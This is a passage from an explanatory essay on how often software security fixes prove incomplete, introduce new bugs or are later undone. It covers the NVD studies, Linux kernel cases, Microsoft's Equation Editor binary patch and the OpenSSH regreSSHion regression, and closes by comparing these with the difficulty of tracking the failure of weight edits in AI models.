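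The researchers started from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that lists publicly known vulnerabilities by number and often links to the change that fixed each one. The 4,080 fixes dealt with 3,094 vulnerabilities. To find failed fixes, they looked for vulnerabilities that had needed more than one change. They searched each project's history for later changes whose descriptions mentioned the vulnerability's number or the original fix.

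They found several changes for 22.0% of the vulnerabilities. In some cases, programmers had made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson counted these as one fix made in pieces. That left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total. The researchers picked 50 of these at random and read the changes:

| What the later change did | Vulnerabilities (of 50) | Estimated share of all vulnerabilities | Median time between changes |
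|---|---|---|---|
| Finished a fix that had left the flaw partly open | 26 | 7.4% | 181.5 days |
| Corrected an error that the fix had caused | 17 | 4.8% | 33 days |

Four vulnerabilities belong in both rows, so about 11% of all vulnerabilities had a defective fix of one kind or the other. The other 11 vulnerabilities in the sample had only harmless follow-ups, such as added documentation.

The 7.4% estimate comes from a sample of 50, so sampling error alone could plausibly put the true rate anywhere from about 5% to 9%. But the true rate is probably higher than the estimate, because the search missed any correction whose author didn't mention the earlier fix and any failure that nobody had noticed yet. Many of the newest failures were probably still hidden when the data ended in December 2016, since half of the incomplete fixes took more than six months to correct. Li and Paxson cite earlier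 studies of ordinary bug fixes that found failure rates of 9% in three Java projects and 15% to 25% in several operating systems.

Most security fixes were small. The median security fix changed seven lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and 59% of security fixes changed only one function.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* covers a longer period, up to May 2025, and 25,113 vulnerabilities. The database listed several patches for 1,646 of them, and three researchers read and classified these. In 830 cases the reason was harmless, as programmers had to repair several versions of a program, or several related programs, separately. In 641 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug.

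Those two figures are 2.6% and 0.5% of all the vulnerabilities, far below Li and Paxson's estimates. The difference in methods could explain the whole gap, though programmers may also have become more careful. The 2026 researchers counted only patches that the database listed. Li and Paxson also searched the projects' own histories, which raised the share of vulnerabilities with several changes from 11.5% to 22.0%. The database's staff seldom return to an entry after publishing it, so they are likely to miss a correction that comes months later.

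The delays support this explanation. The 2026 study gives the time from the first patch to the last for 518 of the incomplete fixes. It was less than a day for 336 of them and more than 30 days for only 37. The database therefore seems to include the quick corrections and miss many of the slow ones, which leave users exposed for longest.

The 2026 researchers found no vulnerability numbered after 2020 whose first patch had introduced another vulnerability. They connect this to stricter rules about when a new flaw should get its own number, so it may reflect a change in record-keeping rather than better patches. When a flaw caused by a fix gets its own number, the original entry may not mention the connection. In almost all the earlier cases, a founder, core developer or early collaborator of the project made the faulty patch, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistakes.

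### How programmers get a fix wrong

In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues identified three common causes of failure among 26 faulty security fixes in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They had finished the work by August 2022. They found the cases by searching 17 databases and mailing lists for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the collection can't show how often fixes fail.

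Some fixes addressed only a symptom of the flaw. In 2017, a developer responded to a kernel flaw by removing an assertion, a check that stops the program when a condition that should always be true is false. Without the assertion, the kernel could release the same memory twice, which was a new vulnerability. The eventual fix took a different approach that avoided both problems.

Other developers understood the flaw but missed the same mistake elsewhere. One fix corrected a permissions error in several of the kernel's file systems but left out tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. A separate fix for tmpfs followed the next year.

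The remaining programmers understood the flaw but made a new mistake while repairing it. In a fix for a flaw numbered in 2005, a programmer had to clear two unused fields so that they wouldn't reveal old contents of memory, but cleared `tem_pad1` twice and never cleared `tem_pad2`. The error went unnoticed for 1,564 days, even though both names were visible in the source code.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* describes another slip of this kind. A Linux file system read a count from the disk, and the first patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count as a number that could be negative, so a very large value turned negative and passed the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. The programmer's mistake in C was the same as changing 77 to 7F in the earlier trampoline.

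Liu and colleagues report that faulty fixes have become rarer since 2010 and that people now discover them sooner, but the evidence is weak. A search that ended in 2022 would miss a mistake made in 2020 that stayed hidden for four years, so recent fixes would look better even if nothing had improved.

The researchers also looked for unrecorded failures by comparing the form of the changes in fixes for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities. They searched for places where programmers had repaired several similar pieces of code and missed others. In one of the two cases they found, developers had fixed a memory flaw for twelve processor families in 2017, but programmers adding Linux support for another family, NDS32, in 2018 reused existing code that still had the flaw.

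The other case involved drivers for digital television equipment. A message had room for six bytes, but some drivers accepted lengths of up to 15. The official fix corrected several of them but missed others that did not check the length at all. The maintainers later added the missing checks as an ordinary bug fix, without a vulnerability number. A survey that relies on those numbers would count the original fix as a success.

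All these programmers had the source code, with its names and comments, and could rebuild and test the program. Their failure rates show how often fixes fail even when the code is readable. Someone editing a binary can make the same mistakes, and can also misread the code or damage it while installing the change. Li and Paxson's 7% failure rate is far below that in 1Password's experiment, where 54% of AI-written patches left the flaw or added another. But 1Password chose difficult flaws and graded every patch, while Li and Paxson counted only the failures that someone later noticed and recorded.

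### Equation Editor from patch to removal

Microsoft's repair of Equation Editor is an unusually well-documented binary patch. The security company Embedi reported the font-name flaw in the summer of 2017. The repaired file is dated 14 August 2017, ten days after Microsoft acknowledged the report. Whoever edited the file could have set that date by hand. Microsoft released the repaired file on 14 November, according to SecurityWeek.

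The functions had to stay at their old addresses, so every new check had to fit into the existing space. In the November analysis, Kolsek worked out how the editor had made room. One function copied text character by character without any limit. The editor added an argument for the size of the destination and made the function stop copying at that size, and the new version was still 14 bytes shorter.

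The two functions that called this one then had to supply the size, which took an extra five-byte instruction in each. In one, the editor made room by keeping a value in a register instead of in memory. The other already contained an unnecessary five-byte jump that the editor could overwrite. Kolsek suspected that the jump was left over from an even earlier hand-made patch.

The six length checks in two other functions also needed space. The original code copied names four bytes at a time, then any leftover bytes one by one. The editor replaced this with code that always copied one byte at a time, which was slightly slower but took fewer instructions and left room for the check. The editor also switched on address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads a program at an unpredictable address so an attacker can't rely on knowing where its code is.

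Kolsek, an expert who had compared the two files function by function, admired the work but in the first version of the analysis credited the rewritten copying function with fixing Embedi's flaw. Kolsek needed Embedi's working attack, published a few days later, to see that one of the six length checks stopped it.

Before that publication, Kolsek's colleagues at 0patch had tried to reconstruct the attack from the few details available. They made a Word document with an extremely long font name, which crashed Equation Editor both before and after they installed Microsoft's update. Kolsek (2018) explains that they had found a different flaw by accident. The updated program cut the font name to 256 bytes, but another function later copied it into a 32-byte space, so up to 224 bytes could overwrite neighbouring memory.

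Luka Treiber of 0patch used the crash to build a document that launched the Windows calculator, a standard way to show that an attacker could run any program. The attack worked even with ASLR switched on. 0patch reported the flaw on 24 November, ten days after Microsoft released the update, and included a repair and a hand-patched copy of the program. Microsoft apparently received seven reports of the flaw. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Kills Old Office Equation Editor Due to New Flaw* lists four teams that found it independently.

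The person who edited the binary had protected several other copy operations into 32-byte buffers but missed this one. The Linux programmers made the same mistake when they left tmpfs out of their fix, even though they had the source code, so the Equation Editor case doesn't show that working on a binary caused the oversight.

In the November analysis, Kolsek expected more hand-made patches because Microsoft "can't simply remove" a program that so many old documents relied on. Microsoft removed it on 9 January 2018. Kolsek later suggested that the company gave up because each such patch can require a new trick for finding space, which is slow and expensive.

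STAR Labs' *CVE-2018-0802* (2018) reproduces the official notice, in which Microsoft states that the update deals with the new flaw "by removing Equation Editor functionality". In a survey of fixes, this would count as a complete success. The drawback for users appears only on a separate Microsoft support page, *Error when editing an equation in Office*. There the company recommends editing old equations with MathType, a third-party program that cost $97 at the time. Kolsek warned that people who needed the old editor might refuse this Office update and all later ones, which would leave them open to other attacks.

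The deletion wasn't final either. Uninstalling the update did not restore the program, but users could copy its files from a computer that didn't have the update yet, and 0patch published instructions for this. One user who restored the program found that it later stopped working, apparently because another Office update had replaced it with an empty file.

Equation Editor went 17 years without a publicly reported vulnerability. Researchers then reported nine within a few months, although most of the code had not changed since 2000. Kolsek's explanation is that many researchers started looking for flaws after Embedi showed how an attacker could reach the program through a Word document. The number of flaws reported in a program therefore depends heavily on how closely people have examined it.

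### Fixes that later disappeared

A later update can undo a correct fix. In 2024, Windows updates undid earlier fixes on some computers running the original version of Windows 10, released in July 2015. Microsoft still supported two editions of that version, one for businesses and one for specialized devices. NIST's *CVE-2024-43491 Detail* dates the problem to the security update of 12 March 2024 and traces it to the servicing stack, the part of Windows that installs updates.

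The servicing stack determines whether an update applies to each of Windows' optional components. According to Microsoft, as quoted by Sophos, the version numbers of new updates "crossed into a range that triggered a code defect". The servicing stack then treated any newly updated component as "not applicable" and restored the version that originally shipped with Windows. Tripwire's *VERT Threat Alert September 2024 Patch Tuesday Analysis* (2024) lists Internet Explorer 11, Windows Media Player and Microsoft's web server among the affected components.

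Krebs on Security (2024) reported that attackers were already known to have used some of the flaws that came back. Microsoft discovered the problem itself and corrected it on 10 September with two updates that users had to install in the right order. For almost six months, the affected components could be less safe on a computer with every update installed than on one that had stopped updating in February. The fixes themselves contained no mistakes, so testing each one more carefully before release would not have prevented the problem.

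More often, a programmer working on something else removes a fix by accident. Apple fixed a flaw in the iPhone's kernel in May 2019 with iOS 12.3, but accidentally brought it back in July with iOS 12.4. The Hacker News (2019) reported that an anonymous researcher noticed this and released a tool that used the flaw to remove Apple's restrictions from up-to-date phones. Apple fixed it again about a week later. The entry for the flaw in Apple's *About the security content of iOS 12.4.1* (2019) includes its number and an acknowledgment of the researcher, but not the earlier fix.

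A flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, stayed fixed for much longer. It let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers reported it in 2006, and the developers fixed it, but a change in October 2020 brought it back. Qualys announced the discovery almost four years later, in July 2024. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) reports that the vulnerable versions made up 31% of the company's customers' internet-facing OpenSSH installations.

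These cases show that reversion happens in major products, but not how common it is. Li and Paxson's search would probably not have counted the OpenSSH fix as a failure, because it worked for 14 years.

Binary patches and weight edits can also be lost when a program is rebuilt or a model is replaced. When programmers fix source code, every later version built from that code includes the fix unless someone removes it. A binary patch exists only in the compiled file, so the flaw returns if the owner rebuilds the program from its old source. Likewise, a weight edit exists only in one model's weights and doesn't carry over to a successor trained from the same data, so someone has to remember to redo and retest it.

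### Weight edits in public use

None of these surveys covers AI models, so they don't give a failure rate for weight edits. The experiments above show that factual edits can fade and that unlearned knowledge can return, but they don't measure how often either happens in the models an AI company's customers use.

Li and Paxson could count failures because most of the information they needed was public. Each vulnerability had a number, each fix was a separate change that anyone could read, and later programmers often mentioned the earlier fix. To create a similar record for a model, its developer would have to publish what each edit was supposed to change, keep the versions from before and after the edit, and repeat the same tests on every later version, including compressed ones. The tests would also have to cover behaviour that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged, or the record would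 omit side effects, as the notice about Equation Editor did.

Outsiders can't reconstruct a record of fixes for a closed model. Kolsek could analyse Microsoft's patch because every Office customer had received both the original and the patched file. People who use a closed model see only its answers, and when an answer changes, the cause could be a weight edit, ordinary training, a filter or new background instructions.

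If the weights are public, anyone can compare two versions number by number. After a ROME edit, only one matrix would differ, which would be as strong a sign of deliberate editing as the unmoved functions in Equation Editor. But the comparison would not show which answers had changed. Unlearning by ordinary training might make small changes across most of the network, and it would then be even harder to tell from the comparison what the developer had meant to remove.

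Many people also look for failed fixes in software, since attackers profit from them and researchers build reputations by reporting them. When an edited model starts to give wrong answers about an obscure town, the few users who may notice are unlikely to connect the errors with an edit to some other fact. Few reported failures would therefore be weak evidence that weight edits work well in practice, just as Equation Editor's 17 years without reported problems were weak evidence that it was safe.

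A typical fix in Li and Paxson's collection changed seven lines that run only in certain situations, while a weight edit usually changes a matrix that the model uses for every input. This difference is a reason to expect more side effects from weight edits, but the software figures can't be used to estimate how many. To find out, developers would have to keep testing edited models after release and publish the failures along with the successes.
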